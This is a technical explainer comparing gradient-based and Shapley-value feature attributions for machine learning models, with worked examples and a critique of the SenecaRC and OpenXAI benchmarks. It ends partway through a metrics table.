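# Gradients and Shapley Values as Ground Truth for Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods

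## What does a feature attribution score claim, and what could make it correct?

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each input feature of a machine learning model, meant to explain a single prediction. Models that inform decisions in medicine, law and finance are often too complicated for a person to read directly, so researchers have proposed dozens of methods for computing such scores. These methods regularly give different scores for the same prediction. To find out which methods to trust, researchers build benchmarks that measure how close each method comes to a set of scores treated as correct, called the reference explanation or "ground truth". Some benchmarks use gradients or model coefficients as the reference, while others use Shapley values or the model's own additive terms. Because these are different quantities, a method that matches one generally won't match the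 others.

### Two questions about one prediction

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a trained model $f$. The model takes an applicant's features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, such as income, existing debt and number of late payments, and returns a score $f(x)$. One applicant scores 54, while the average applicant scores 70.

A loan officer could ask how an applicant's score would change if one feature changed slightly and the rest stayed the same. Another thousand euros of debt, for example, might lower the score by 0.3 points. This change measures the model's sensitivity to debt at the applicant's current feature values.

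The officer could also ask how much of the score is due to each feature. This needs a point of comparison, since "due to the debt" only means something relative to some other level of debt. Compared with the average applicant, this applicant scores 16 points lower. An output decomposition divides that difference among the features, and one possible decomposition is −20 for late payments, −4 for debt and +8 for income.

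Sensitivities and decompositions have different units. A sensitivity is measured in points per euro or points per late payment, so the sensitivity to debt changes if the bank starts recording debt in thousands of euros. The amounts in a decomposition are all in points, so we can add them.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make the same distinction and show that sensitivity and decomposition can rank features in opposite order even in a linear model. They call sensitivity "local" attribution and decomposition "global" attribution. These names are a little confusing because most other papers call any explanation of a single prediction local, which includes both kinds.

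### What the methods compute

The gradient is the exact measure of sensitivity at a point. It collects the partial derivatives of the output with respect to each feature:

$$\nabla f(x) = \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(x), \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}(x) \right)$$

SmoothGrad, a common variant, averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input. The resulting scores are smoother but still measure sensitivity.

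An output decomposition needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the features being absent. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify this by the way people assign blame: to blame an outcome on a cause is to compare it, tacitly, with what would have happened without the cause. For an image classifier they suggest a black image. For the loan model the baseline could be the average applicant, an applicant with zeros everywhere, or a whole set of past applicants (a background distribution). Given a baseline, the usual requirement on the scores $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$ is completeness:

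$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

With a background distribution, the average output over that set replaces $f(x')$. Game theorists call completeness "efficiency", and SHAP researchers call it "local accuracy". Sundararajan and colleagues consider it clearly desirable when people use the output as a number and not just to pick the top class. Their example, a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit features, is close to the bank's. But completeness fixes only the total. Infinitely many lists of scores add up to −16, and the decomposition methods differ in how they pick one.

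Gradient × input multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's own value, $x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$. Its inventors wanted sharper heat maps for images. Ancona and colleagues justify it better by explaining that the product turns a rate of change into an amount, with zero as the implicit baseline. These amounts are complete for a linear model, meaning that they sum to $f(x) - f(0)$, but not for most other models, because the slope can change between zero and $x$.

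Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, repairs this by averaging the slope over the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr) \, d\alpha$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the output at fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line from $x'$ to $x$. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over features of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the partial derivative at that point. Integrating from 0 to 1 shows that the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. So a method can be based entirely on gradients without measuring sensitivity at $x$.

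Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features and the payoff is the model's output. The calculation requires a value function $v(S)$, a rule that gives the output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. A loan model cannot run with half the form blank, so the rule has to fill the gaps somehow, and different ways of filling them give different Shapley values. Now add the features one at a time, in some order, and note how much $v$ changes when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders:

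$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \bigl[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. The changes within any one order sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, so their averages do too, which means that Shapley values also satisfy completeness. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies both completeness and three further conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists these conditions: interchangeable features must get equal scores, a feature that never changes $v$ must get zero, and the scores must be linear in $v$.

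Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied Shapley values to model predictions under the name SHAP. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the actual output $f(x)$ and the expected output when no feature is known. Computing them exactly requires a sum over sets of features, and the number of sets doubles with every added feature. Practical tools therefore either estimate the scores or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model, such as an ensemble of decision trees.

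### The awkward case of LIME

LIME is harder to place. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to fit a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. The procedure first describes the input by a list of components that are present, for example the words of a text. It then makes many copies with some components switched off, runs the model on each copy $z$, and gives each copy a weight $\pi_x(z)$ that is larger the closer the copy is to the original. Finally it fits a linear function $g$ that keeps the weighted error small, where $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that describes the copy:

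$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \, \bigl( f(z) - g(z') \bigr)^2$$

The coefficients of $g$ are the scores.

A LIME coefficient on "this word is present" estimates how much the output rises when the word is there compared with when it is not. That is a contribution against a baseline, although LIME's stated aim, to match the model's behaviour in the vicinity of the input, sounds like sensitivity. The LIME paper's opening example also fits the contribution reading, since sneezing and headache count towards a diagnosis of flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Lundberg and Lee accordingly class LIME with the additive methods. Their estimator KernelSHAP is the same kind of regression with the one choice of weights that yields Shapley values. LIME's own weights in general do not yield them, so its scores can fail completeness.

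For tables of numbers, like the bank's, the standard software does something else again. It cuts each feature's range into bins, four by default, and records only whether a perturbed copy falls into the same bin as the applicant. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what the scores converge to with many samples. When the weights are nearly equal, the score of feature $i$ with $p$ bins is

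$$\frac{p}{p-1} \Bigl( \mathbb{E}\bigl[ f \mid x_i \text{ in the applicant's bin} \bigr] - \mathbb{E}[f] \Bigr)$$

with averages over LIME's own perturbed samples. This is a comparison between the applicant's income bracket and all brackets. Two applicants who share every bracket get identical scores even if their outputs differ, so the scores cannot add up to the output for both. Binning also costs the method what *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) calls "the obvious link with the gradient". Without binning that link returns, and Garreau and von Luxburg cite a proof that LIME then comes close to gradient-based methods. A benchmark that reports a result for "LIME" without naming the implementation therefore leaves open which quantity it graded.

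The differences between methods are easy to see for a linear model $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, because every method then has a simple closed form. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) sorts methods by what they return for such a model. Some return the weight $w_i$, and others return the weight times the input, $w_i x_i$, which is the decomposition for a baseline of zero. LIME with bins returns neither.

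| Method | Score of feature $i$ in a linear model | Complete for other models? | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | $w_i$ | no | sensitivity |
| LIME with continuous noise, no bins | $w_i$ | no | sensitivity |
| Gradient × input | $w_i x_i$ | generally not | decomposition |
| Integrated gradients | $w_i (x_i - x'_i)$ | yes | decomposition |
| SHAP, features treated as independent | $w_i (x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$ | yes | decomposition |
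| LIME with components switched to zero | $w_i x_i$ | not guaranteed | decomposition, approximately |
| LIME with bins | $w_i$ × (mean of the input's bin − average mean of the other bins) | no | comparison of value ranges |

### Three sources for a reference explanation

A benchmark has to get its reference explanation from somewhere: from people, from the process that generated the data, or from the model.

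People can mark what they think should matter. For image classifiers, they draw boxes around the object, and the benchmark measures how much of the attribution falls inside the box. A bank could likewise ask its underwriters which entries in a file decided the case. But the model may rely on something else. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which pixels on the leaf also receive attribution. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), on heat maps for image classifiers, also argues that an outline of a bird is not ground truth if the classifier uses the background too.

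Researchers who generate their own data know which features determine the label. SenecaRC, for example, labels artificial data with a polynomial. According to *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Rahnama, 2023), it then obtains the reference by finding the point on the model's decision boundary nearest to the input and taking the polynomial's derivative there. This reference is the sensitivity of the polynomial, not of the model. The source of a reference and the quantity it contains are separate choices.

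A data-based reference can be wrong about a model, because the model may reach the same labels using a different rule. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. *AttributionLab* (2023) cites this effect to argue that even a network with 100% accuracy on a dataset may not have learned the true labelling rule. *XAI-Units* (2025) raises the same doubt about OpenXAI, a public benchmark suite whose synthetic data yield reference scores only if the model is assumed to be the most accurate one possible.

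That leaves the model. In this sense the reference consists of the features that actually influence the prediction, in the definition of *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), whether or not the model has learned the right relationships. Neither the underwriters' opinions nor the real causes of default enter into it, which is why only this kind of reference concerns the model alone. The difficulty is access. If one could read the correct scores off a complex model, as Rahnama points out, nobody would call it a black box or need an attribution method for it. Researchers get round this by building networks by hand, so that they know what each part does, or by testing the methods on models simple enough to read. Logistic regression is the standard case. Its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability $p$ of a class and $1 -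 p$, are a plain sum:

$$\log \frac{p}{1 - p} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j x_j$$

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that whether an explanation should concern the model alone depends on the application. Their two examples, credit risk and biological discovery, call for different choices. A bank that has to account for its own scoring model needs an explanation of that model.

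### The blame problem

Suppose a researcher generates loan data in which only late payments determine default, but postcode correlates with late payments, and the trained model uses postcode. An attribution method that gives postcode a high score is correct about the model. A benchmark that scores attributions against how the data was generated would still count that as an error, and would reward a method that incorrectly gave postcode a score of zero.

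A poor result may be the fault of the model rather than the explanation, and the evaluation doesn't show which. Rahnama calls this the blame problem. Sundararajan and colleagues had already reported in 2017 that they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

References from people and from synthetic data both suffer from the blame problem. Rahnama argues that tests without a reference do too, such as deleting the features with the highest scores and checking whether the output changes. In one illustration, LIME gives high scores to the body of a bird, the tester blanks out the body, and the network still recognises a bird. This result counts against LIME in the test, although the network may simply be unreliable on mutilated images. The example is less clear-cut than Rahnama makes it,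 since the rest of the picture may have contained enough information to recognise a bird, in which case LIME's scores were too high. But a tester who cannot decide between these readings still cannot tell whether LIME or the network is at fault. Retraining the network on the altered images does not settle the question either, because the retrained network may no longer represent the one under study.

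Even when the model's formula is known, as in logistic regression, a benchmark can mark a correct explanation as wrong by comparing it with the wrong reference. Rahnama concedes that success on such simple models may not carry over to complex ones, but goes slightly too far in concluding that any remaining mismatch is the explanation's fault. A method can compute the gradient of the log-odds exactly and still differ from every term $w_j x_j$. A benchmark that uses those terms as its reference grades a sensitivity as if it were a decomposition. Grading SHAP against $w_j$ is the reverse mistake.

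Researchers who agree to take the reference from the model can still disagree about which quantity to take. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, note that the field has no agreed definition of "attribution". Han and colleagues treat an explanation as a simple model that stands in for a complicated one, so an explanation of a linear model should recover its weights. On continuous data, gradients do this, but the standard forms of LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients do not. Rahnama objects that the weights are the same for every applicant and so cannot explain one applicant's result, and *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) considers plain gradients unsuitable for measuring a feature's individual effect on a prediction. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network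 Visualization* (2019) shows that no list of feature scores can satisfy both demands in general, because a linear model with $D$ features has $D + 1$ parameters, the weights and the intercept, and $D$ scores cannot represent all of them. Sarpong and Commey consider the question of which explanation is correct "usually ill-posed" until someone states the assumptions behind it. On that view, a benchmark can expose errors only in methods that aim at the quantity it uses as its reference.

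## When do gradients and Shapley values disagree?

Gradients and Shapley values disagree even for linear models, where both can be computed exactly, so the disagreement does not come from sampling error or a poor approximation.

### A linear model with two features

The model $f(a, b) = 2a - b$ outputs −2 for the input $a = 0.5$, $b = 3$. If the background distribution has mean $(1, 0)$, the output at the mean is 2, so a decomposition has to divide a difference of −4 between $a$ and $b$.

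The gradient is $(2, -1)$ at every input. To compute the Shapley values, we start from the mean, where the output is 2, and set the features to their actual values one at a time. If we set $a$ first, the output falls to 1, a change of −1, and setting $b$ then takes it to −2, a change of −3. If we set $b$ first, the output falls to −1, a change of −3, and setting $a$ then takes it to −2, a change of −1. Each feature contributes the same amount in both orders, so the Shapley values are $(-1, -3)$.

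| Score | $a$ | $b$ | Sum | What the sum equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −1 | 1 | no output difference from a baseline |
| Coefficient × value | 1 | −3 | −2 | $f(x) - f(0, 0)$ |
| Shapley value | −1 | −3 | −4 | $f(x) - f(1, 0)$ |

The gradient ranks $a$ first because one unit of $a$ changes the output twice as much as one unit of $b$, but the Shapley values rank $b$ first because $b$ is three units from its mean and $a$ is only half a unit from its own. The two methods also give $a$ opposite signs. Its gradient is positive because raising $a$ would raise the output, while its Shapley value is negative because $a$ is below average here, which lowers the output compared with the average input. Similarly, a loan applicant with a low income would score higher with more income, but their current income counts against them. Both attributions are correct, but a benchmark that uses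 the coefficients as its reference would mark the Shapley values as wrong.

The same calculation works for any linear model $f(x) = c + \sum_j w_j x_j$ whose features have background means $\mu_j$. If the value function fills in unknown features independently of the known ones, then

$$v(S) = c + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j \mu_j$$

When feature $i$ joins $S$, one term changes from $w_i \mu_i$ to $w_i x_i$ and the rest stay as they were:

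$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = w_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $S$, so adding feature $i$ changes the value by the same amount in every order, and the average over orders is $\phi_i = w_i (x_i - \mu_i)$. (A value function that accounts for correlations between features gives different values.) Only the mean of the background matters, so a bank would get the same Shapley values from a thousand past applicants as from a single applicant with their average feature values.

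By the formula, the signs differ whenever a feature with a nonzero coefficient lies below its mean, which is about half the time for a symmetric distribution. The order of two features reverses when the one with the smaller coefficient is far enough from its mean, relative to the other, to offset that coefficient. In the example, the coefficient of $a$ is twice that of $b$, but $b$ is six times as far from its mean, so the Shapley values put $b$ first. If $a$ and $b$ were independent and normally distributed with the same spread, this would happen for about 30% of inputs.

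Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when all features are on a common scale. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) fits a linear model to a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients, whose ten features are centred and scaled to the same spread. The coefficients are 399 for body mass index, 291 for one of the blood measurements, 4.9 for blood pressure and zero for the other seven features. The gradient ranks body mass index first for every patient. But the Shapley value of body mass index is zero for a patient whose body mass index is exactly average, and the blood measurement has the larger Shapley value in magnitude whenever it is more than 1.37 times as far from its mean as body mass index is.

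When features have no common scale, the choice of units can reverse the gradient's ranking. If $a$ is measured in hundredths of a unit, the gradient becomes $(0.02, -1)$ and $b$ ranks first, while the Shapley values stay at $(-1, -3)$. Sundararajan and Najmi make this stability an axiom called affine scale invariance. Under this axiom, a temperature should get the same score in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Coefficient times value satisfies half of the axiom, since the product doesn't change with the unit but does change with the zero point.

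### Saturation and interaction

In a linear model, the slope is the same everywhere, so gradients and Shapley values disagree only because of the distances $x_i - \mu_i$. In a nonlinear model, the slope can also change between the baseline and the input.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny neural network that has a single feature:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$$

The function $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$, the gradient and gradient × input are both 0. But the output has risen by 1 from its value at the baseline $x = 0$, so any complete method must give the single feature a score of 1. SmoothGrad raises the score only to about 0.02, because with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5, about 2% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1.

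Sundararajan and colleagues treat the zero gradient as a defect. They require a feature to get a nonzero score whenever the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and have different outputs. They call this axiom "Sensitivity(a)", which is confusing because exact measures of sensitivity fail it. The zero is correct if the question is whether a slightly smaller $x$ would change the output, and wrong only if the question is what produced the output of 1.

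Interactions between features cause a different kind of disagreement. For $f(a, b) = ab$ at $(2, 3)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, each partial derivative equals the other feature's value, so the gradient is $(3, 2)$, which ranks $a$ above $b$. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. In either order, the first feature adds nothing because the product is still zero, and the second adds 6. The Shapley values are therefore $(3, 3)$, a tie.

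Gradient × input also gives a tie, but at $(6, 6)$, so the scores sum to 12 although the output is 6. Each feature receives the whole product because each partial derivative holds the other feature at its full value. Similarly, gradient × input counts a product of three features three times.

The decomposition of a product also depends heavily on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey use the same function at $(1, 1)$. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients give $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. With a baseline of $(1, 0)$, they give $(0, 1)$ because only the second feature differs from the baseline. The gradient is $(1, 1)$ in both cases because it doesn't use a baseline. Sarpong and Commey call this "disagreement without error" because each decomposition is correct for its own baseline.

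### Slopes accumulated along a path

Gradients and Shapley values are still closely related, which is easiest to see with integrated gradients. These average the slope along the line from the baseline to the input, then multiply by the distance. For the saturating network, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1. For the product, the slope with respect to $a$ rises from 0 to 3, so the average is 1.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 3.

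Shapley values with a single baseline also accumulate slopes, but along different paths from integrated gradients. With two features, $a$ and $b$, the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a rectangle. Changing $a$ first and then $b$ follows two edges of the rectangle, and the reverse order follows the other two. The change in output along each edge is the slope accumulated along it. With $d$ features, there are $d!$ such paths along the edges of a box, and the Shapley value averages over all of them, whereas integrated gradients use only the diagonal from the baseline to the input.

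Sundararajan and Najmi show how Shapley values can turn into integrated gradients. They divide each feature's change from the baseline to the input into $m$ small steps and treat each step as a separate player. A random order of all the steps traces a staircase path from the baseline to the input. As $m$ grows, these paths concentrate around the straight line between the two points. For a smooth model, the summed Shapley values of each feature's steps then approach that feature's integrated gradients attribution.

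With whole features as players, the two methods can give different results. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, Sundararajan and Najmi report integrated gradients of 180 and 36 and Shapley values of 170 and 46. Both pairs sum to the output of 216. The gradient is 108 for both features, so it rates them as equal where the decompositions put the first feature far ahead. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, Sundararajan and colleagues find that integrated gradients give everything to $x_1$, the smaller value along the whole diagonal, while the Shapley values are ½ each. They consider it "somewhat subjective" which of the two is better. (Sundararajan and Najmi give Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for the same function at $(5, 1)$, but this seems to be a slip, because their own definition yields ½ each.)

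There is a second connection, which holds for any value function, even if the model has no gradient. It goes back to the game theorist Guillermo Owen in 1972. Suppose each feature $j$ is known with probability $q_j$, independently of the others. The expected value of the game is then a smooth function of these probabilities, called the multilinear extension:

$$g(q) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S) \prod_{j \in S} q_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - q_j)$$

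Now set all the probabilities to the same number $t$ and take the derivative with respect to $q_i$:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial q_i}(t, \dots, t) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} t^{|S|} (1 - t)^{d - 1 - |S|} \bigl[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr]$$

Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe this derivative as the expected marginal contribution of feature $i$ when every other feature joins with probability $t$. Owen proved that its average over all $t$ is the Shapley value:

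$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial q_i}(t, \dots, t) \, dt$$

The proof uses one identity, which *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) calls the Beta integral. The integral of $t^{s}(1-t)^{d-1-s}$ from 0 to 1 equals $s!\,(d-1-s)!/d!$, which is the weight of a set of size $s$ in Shapley's formula. For an intuitive explanation, suppose every feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. These times put the features in a random order, and a feature that arrives at time $t$ finds each of the others already there with probability $t$. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (Okhrati and Lipani, 2020) uses the integral to estimate Shapley values by sampling.

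So a Shapley value is an average derivative with respect to the probability that a feature is known, rather than the feature's value. In the saturating network, the output is 0 when $x$ is unknown and 1 when $x$ is known, so $g(q) = q$. The slope of $g$ is 1 everywhere, although the network itself is flat at $x = 2$.

For some models the two kinds of derivative do match. Call a model multilinear if no feature is multiplied by itself, as in $ab$ or $2a - b$. Moving each feature a fraction $q_j$ of the way from the baseline to the input then produces the output

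$$f\bigl(x'_1 + q_1 (x_1 - x'_1), \dots, x'_d + q_d (x_d - x'_d)\bigr)$$

This expression is multilinear in $q$ and equals $v(S)$ whenever every $q_j$ is 0 or 1. A game has only one multilinear extension (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022, *Faith-Shap*), so the expression must be $g(q)$. By the chain rule, the derivative of $g$ with respect to $q_i$ is $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the partial derivative of $f$, and Owen's integral becomes the formula for integrated gradients. This is why both methods give $(3, 3)$ for the product. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) uses the same equality to compute such scores with finitely many evaluations of the model.

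It also explains the sum of 12. For the product, $g(q) = 6 q_a q_b$, and the derivative along the diagonal is $6t$ for each feature. Gradient × input uses the derivative at the end of the path, $t = 1$, which is 6, while the Shapley value is the average derivative over the path, which is 3.

Taking the derivative at any other single point generally violates completeness as well. According to Liu and colleagues, the Banzhaf value, another score from game theory, uses only the derivative at $t = \tfrac12$. For a product of three features that all equal 1, with a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are ⅓ each, but the Banzhaf values are ¼ each, which leaves a quarter of the output unassigned.

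Integrated gradients therefore belong with Shapley values, since both accumulate differences from a baseline, whereas the gradient itself is a derivative at one point.

### Height and slope

Lundberg and Lee define a SHAP explanation as a linear function, $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The coefficient $\phi_i$ is the change in this function when feature $i$ goes from absent to present, not the effect of a small change in $x_i$. The confusion arises partly because the word "linear" can lead readers to interpret the coefficients as slopes with respect to $x_i$.

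Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, a paper on the relation between SHAP and additive models, develop this into an argument against testing SHAP with gradients. Their starting point is a model made of separate curves, one for each feature:

$$F(x) = f_\varnothing + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

We can shift each curve so that its average over the data is zero, and add the shifts to the constant $f_\varnothing$. If the features are independent, adding feature $i$ to any set of known features then changes the expected output by $f_i(x_i)$, so the Shapley value is $f_i(x_i)$, the height of the curve at the input. The gradient is the slope there, $f_i'(x_i)$. The linear formula $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ is the special case in which the curve is a straight line that crosses zero at the mean.

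Another of their examples shows how little a curve's height at a point has to do with its slope there. For $\cos(2\pi x_1) + \sin(2\pi x_2)$, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1, the Shapley value of the first feature is $\cos(2\pi x_1)$. At $x_1 = 0$, this value is at its maximum of 1 and the slope is zero. At $x_1 = \tfrac14$, the value is zero and the slope is −6.28, which is as steep as the curve gets. The two measures would therefore rank inputs in opposite orders by how much the first feature matters.

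Enouen and Liu conclude that gradient-like tests of SHAP are "ill-posed". They add that someone who wants to know the sensitivity can compute SHAP scores for a range of values of $x_i$ and take the slope of the resulting curve, which for an additive model is exactly the partial derivative of $F$. A single SHAP score is the height of this curve at one point and contains no information about the slope there, so a mismatch with the gradient is not evidence of an error in SHAP. This argument is convincing, but it does not show that heights are more useful than slopes.

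The argument is also weaker for models with interactions. Enouen and Liu show that the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the features involved. For the model $ab$ with a baseline of zero, the Shapley value of $a$ is therefore $ab/2$. Its slope with respect to $a$ is $b/2$, or 1.5 at the input $(2, 3)$, while the partial derivative of the model is 3. A tester who took the slope of the SHAP curve as the model's sensitivity would be wrong by a factor of two.

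*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction with a model whose output jumps at $x_1 = 0$. The output is $2x_2^2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise, and both features follow a standard normal distribution. At $x_2 = 2$, the output is 8 if $x_1$ is positive and −4 otherwise. The Shapley value of $x_1$ at this $x_2$ is 3.75 for every positive $x_1$ and −3.75 for every negative one, however far $x_1$ is from zero. The partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist.

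They also fitted a linear model to the neighbourhood of each input. For $x_1$ between −0.4 and 0, it gave $x_1$ a positive score, which they call misleading. The score is misleading as a measure of contribution, since a negative $x_1$ lowers the output, but it is correct as a measure of sensitivity, since a small increase in $x_1$ would take the output from −4 to 8. The sign flips for the same reason that the sign of $a$ does in the linear example.

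### When the rankings agree

Features are usually ranked by the absolute values of their scores. In a decomposition from a single baseline, each feature's score is its distance from the baseline multiplied by an average slope. The decomposition's ranking is certain to match the gradient's if all features are equally far from the baseline and their average slopes are in the same order as their slopes at the input.

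Linear models always meet the condition on slopes. The condition on distances holds, for example, in a linear text classifier whose features record whether a word is present, if the baseline is an empty text. Every word in the input is then at distance 1, so its gradient, coefficient × value and Shapley value are identical. If the background is instead a collection of real texts, the Shapley value of a word in the input becomes $w_i(1 - p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of texts that contain the word. Common words then rank lower, so the order can again differ from that of the coefficients.

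Averaging over many inputs also brings the rankings closer together. In a linear model, the average size of a feature's Shapley value is $|w_i|$ times the feature's average distance from its mean. If all features have the same average distance, the overall ranking matches the ranking by $|w_i|$, even though the rankings for individual inputs often do not. A study that compares only overall importance could therefore miss the disagreement.

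In a smooth nonlinear model, the average slope approaches the slope at the input as the baseline moves towards the input. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues do something similar with Neighbourhood SHAP, which replaces missing features with values from data points near the input. But Shapley values still depend on each feature's distance from the baseline. In the linear example, a baseline a tenth as far away in the same direction gives Shapley values of $(-0.1, -0.3)$, and $b$ still ranks first.

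The two references agree more often on which features the model ignores. An ignored feature has a gradient of zero everywhere, and its Shapley value is zero as long as the value function fills in unknown features independently. In the diabetes model, this applies to seven of the ten features. A benchmark that checks only whether a method separates used features from unused ones will therefore often give the same result with either reference. The exceptions are used features that score zero, such as a saturated feature under the gradient or a feature at its mean under the Shapley values.

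## Are gradients and model coefficients a fair ground truth?

Gradients and model coefficients are a fair ground truth for methods that measure sensitivity, but not for methods that divide a model's output among its features. Benchmarks that use them often grade both kinds of method on the same scale. Two such benchmarks are SenecaRC, which uses the derivatives of the formula that generated its artificial data, and OpenXAI, which uses the weights of a logistic regression.

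### SenecaRC and the slope at the decision boundary

Guidotti (2020), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, proposed testing explanation methods on artificial classifiers, where the tester knows the reason for every decision. SenecaRC is the part of this proposal that deals with formulas and feature scores. Its reference is the set of the formula's partial derivatives at the point on the model's decision boundary nearest to the input.

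Taking the derivatives at the boundary instead of at the input matters whenever the formula is not linear. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" if $b - a^2$ is positive. The input $a = 0.2$, $b = 1.4$ is classified as "yes", and the nearest point on the boundary is $(1, 1)$. The partial derivatives are $-2a$ and 1, so the reference at the boundary is $(-2, 1)$, and $a$ ranks first. At the input, the derivatives are $(-0.4, 1)$, and $b$ ranks first. SenecaRC would therefore mark the exact gradient at the input as wrong.

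If the formula is also the classifier, the reference still has a clear meaning, because it points along the shortest route from the input to a different decision. The shortest line from an input to a smooth boundary meets the boundary at a right angle, and the formula's gradient at that point is also perpendicular to the boundary. In the example, this route raises $a$ by 0.8 and lowers $b$ by 0.4, so $a$ changes twice as much as $b$. The reference therefore reflects a kind of sensitivity, but of the decision rather than the output at $x$. It also depends on the units of the features, because they determine which route is shortest.

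A linear formula has the same derivatives everywhere, so it doesn't matter where SenecaRC takes them. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, illustrate this with the formula $2x_0 - x_1$. They draw a thousand noisy points from it and train a logistic regression that reaches 98% accuracy. They report that SenecaRC's reference is $(1, -1)$ for every point. The derivative is $(2, -1)$, so either the software rescales the values or the reported value is a mistake. The difference matters because $(1, -1)$ makes the two features equally important.

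Rahnama counts SenecaRC among the benchmarks with a blame problem, because a trained model may not have learned the formula. This is true of the illustration, which takes its boundary from the logistic regression and its derivatives from the formula. But Guidotti describes the classifiers themselves as synthetic and transparent. If the classifier under test is the formula, the blame problem disappears, because no model had to learn it.

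### OpenXAI and the weights of a logistic regression

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) takes the reference from a trained model instead. It uses seven real datasets, on subjects such as credit, income, criminal records and heart disease, and one synthetic dataset. It rescales every feature to between 0 and 1 and trains a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset. For the logistic regression, the reference is its weight vector $w$. The paper then runs six attribution methods and a control that assigns random scores on up to a thousand test inputs per dataset.

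Rahnama and colleagues found this choice of reference only in the released code, but the latest version of the paper states it in an appendix. The results for the synthetic data confirm it. These data have ten clusters, each with its own randomly drawn labelling weights. The gradient of a logistic regression points in the same direction everywhere, so it could not match ten different sets of weights. Yet it gets a perfect score, so the reference must be the logistic regression's own weights here too.

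Six metrics compare a method's scores with the reference. The table below shows them for the two-feature model $2a - b$ from the previous section, where the coefficients are $(2, -1)$ and the Shapley values are $(-1, -3)$. It also gives Agarwal and colleagues' results on HELOC, a dataset of about 10,000 applications for home equity loans.

| Metric | What it measures | Shapley values for $2a - b$, $K = 2$ | SHAP on HELOC | LIME on HELOC | Random scores on HELOC |
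|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $K$ features that both lists have in common | 1 | 0.195 | 0.910 | 0.149 |
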